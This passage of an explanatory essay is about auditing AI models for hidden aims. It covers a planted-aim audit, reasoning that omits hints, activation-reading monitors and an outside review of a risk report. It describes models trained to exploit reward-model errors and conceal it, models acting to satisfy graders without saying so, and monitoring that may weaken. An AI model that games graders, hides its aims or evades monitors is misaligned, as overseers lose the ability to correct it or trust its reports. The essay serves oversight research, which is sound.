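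In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stood out during training drove how the agents' goals carried over. If the same is true of language models, it might be a bad idea to leave a test file where a model can open it while writing code.

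### Looking for a planted aim

The contrastive test works only if someone already suspects that a model may be pleasing its grader. An audit starts with less information. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried an audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) on a model in which they had planted an aim.

In one experiment, researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score responses in place of human raters during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. Afterwards, it also exploited errors that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and that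 adding chocolate to recipes was only one way of doing so.

Four teams who did not know the model's aim then tried to find it, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. They searched the data, tried to get the model to reveal its aim, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that a person can label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, which is roughly the access a shopper has to her assistant.

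Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later published a replica of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. They report that methods from the exercise informed audits of production models.

Suppose an audit detects a hidden aim three times in four and never reports one that isn't there. An inspector who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an assistant has such an aim should lower that to 20% after a clean audit. The audit is much stronger evidence than a record of 3,000 good purchases, which left an inspector about 49% confident that she had the commission-driven assistant. But four teams are too few to establish a detection rate, and because they investigated only one model, which did have a hidden aim, they couldn't show how often auditors would report one that isn't there.

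Planted aims may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. Differences in their internal activity on the first few words of random text were enough to indicate the subject of that training. An aim that developed gradually over a long and varied training run may leave no such trace.

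Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only that a model lacks the hidden aims the auditors looked for, so an assistant that buys the first product on every page would pass. To find evidence of a good aim, auditors could study a mix of assistants, some trained to serve the user's interests and others trained to follow habits that usually suit her. If the auditors could identify the first group and correctly predict its choices in new situations, their favourable verdict on an unfamiliar assistant would be stronger evidence that it aims to serve the user.

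### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest place to look for a model's aims, and it sometimes shows them plainly, as o3's did with the even number. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

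Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

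Højmark and colleagues found the same kind of omission. In their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of trials but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of trials, a model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. The researchers therefore measure what a model does after its information about the grader changes, regardless of what it writes.

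Models may be leaving more out of their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

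If a shopping assistant writes that it chose a light vacuum cleaner because of the user's bad back, an inspector could delete any mention of the bad back from the user's messages and see whether the assistant still buys the light model. If it does, the bad back was probably not the reason.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Atkinson's project on benevolence gave up on measuring machines' internal states as too difficult, but researchers can now measure some of them. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations, and a monitor can learn which patterns in them go with a particular subject.

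Højmark and colleagues describe two findings from Anthropic. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal patterns for tasks that were easier or harder to cheat on, and the distinction became stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the pattern associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. These effects are stronger evidence than the pattern alone, because a model can represent a grader without this changing its behavior.

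Such monitors detect only what people designed them to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a more open-ended tool that translates activations into ordinary text. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

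This training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the pair could learn wording that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads readers. In practice, the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested. For example, they showed that a model had inferred a user's occupation from the conversation. The researchers also checked their main findings with other methods.

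Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it helped explain some behaviour relevant to safety. They also gave it to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. That is an advance on the 2025 exercise, where the successful teams had the data. However, the agents still needed access to the model's activations.

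In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work to building tools that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text is now practical enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in its products. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

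These monitors are mostly designed to detect misbehaviour. Finding information about the user's bad back in an assistant's activations would not show that the assistant cares about her health, since a manipulative assistant could use the same information to sell her an expensive back brace. A better test would be to suppress that information inside the model. If the assistant then switched to the heavy vacuum cleaner, but didn't change its choice when researchers suppressed information about commissions or graders, concern for her back would be a plausible explanation of its behaviour.

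### An outside review

Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence to estimate how dangerous its models are. Its August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR, an outside evaluation group, reviews such reports. For its earlier review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version.

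METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

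Anthropic and METR were asking about catastrophes, and avoiding those is a much lower standard than acting for a user's benefit. A model could meet it and still routinely recommend sponsored flights. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for their verdict with each new model. A shopper could reach a similar verdict about her assistant by giving it a payment card with a $50 limit. Her losses would be small, but she still wouldn't know whom it was shopping for.
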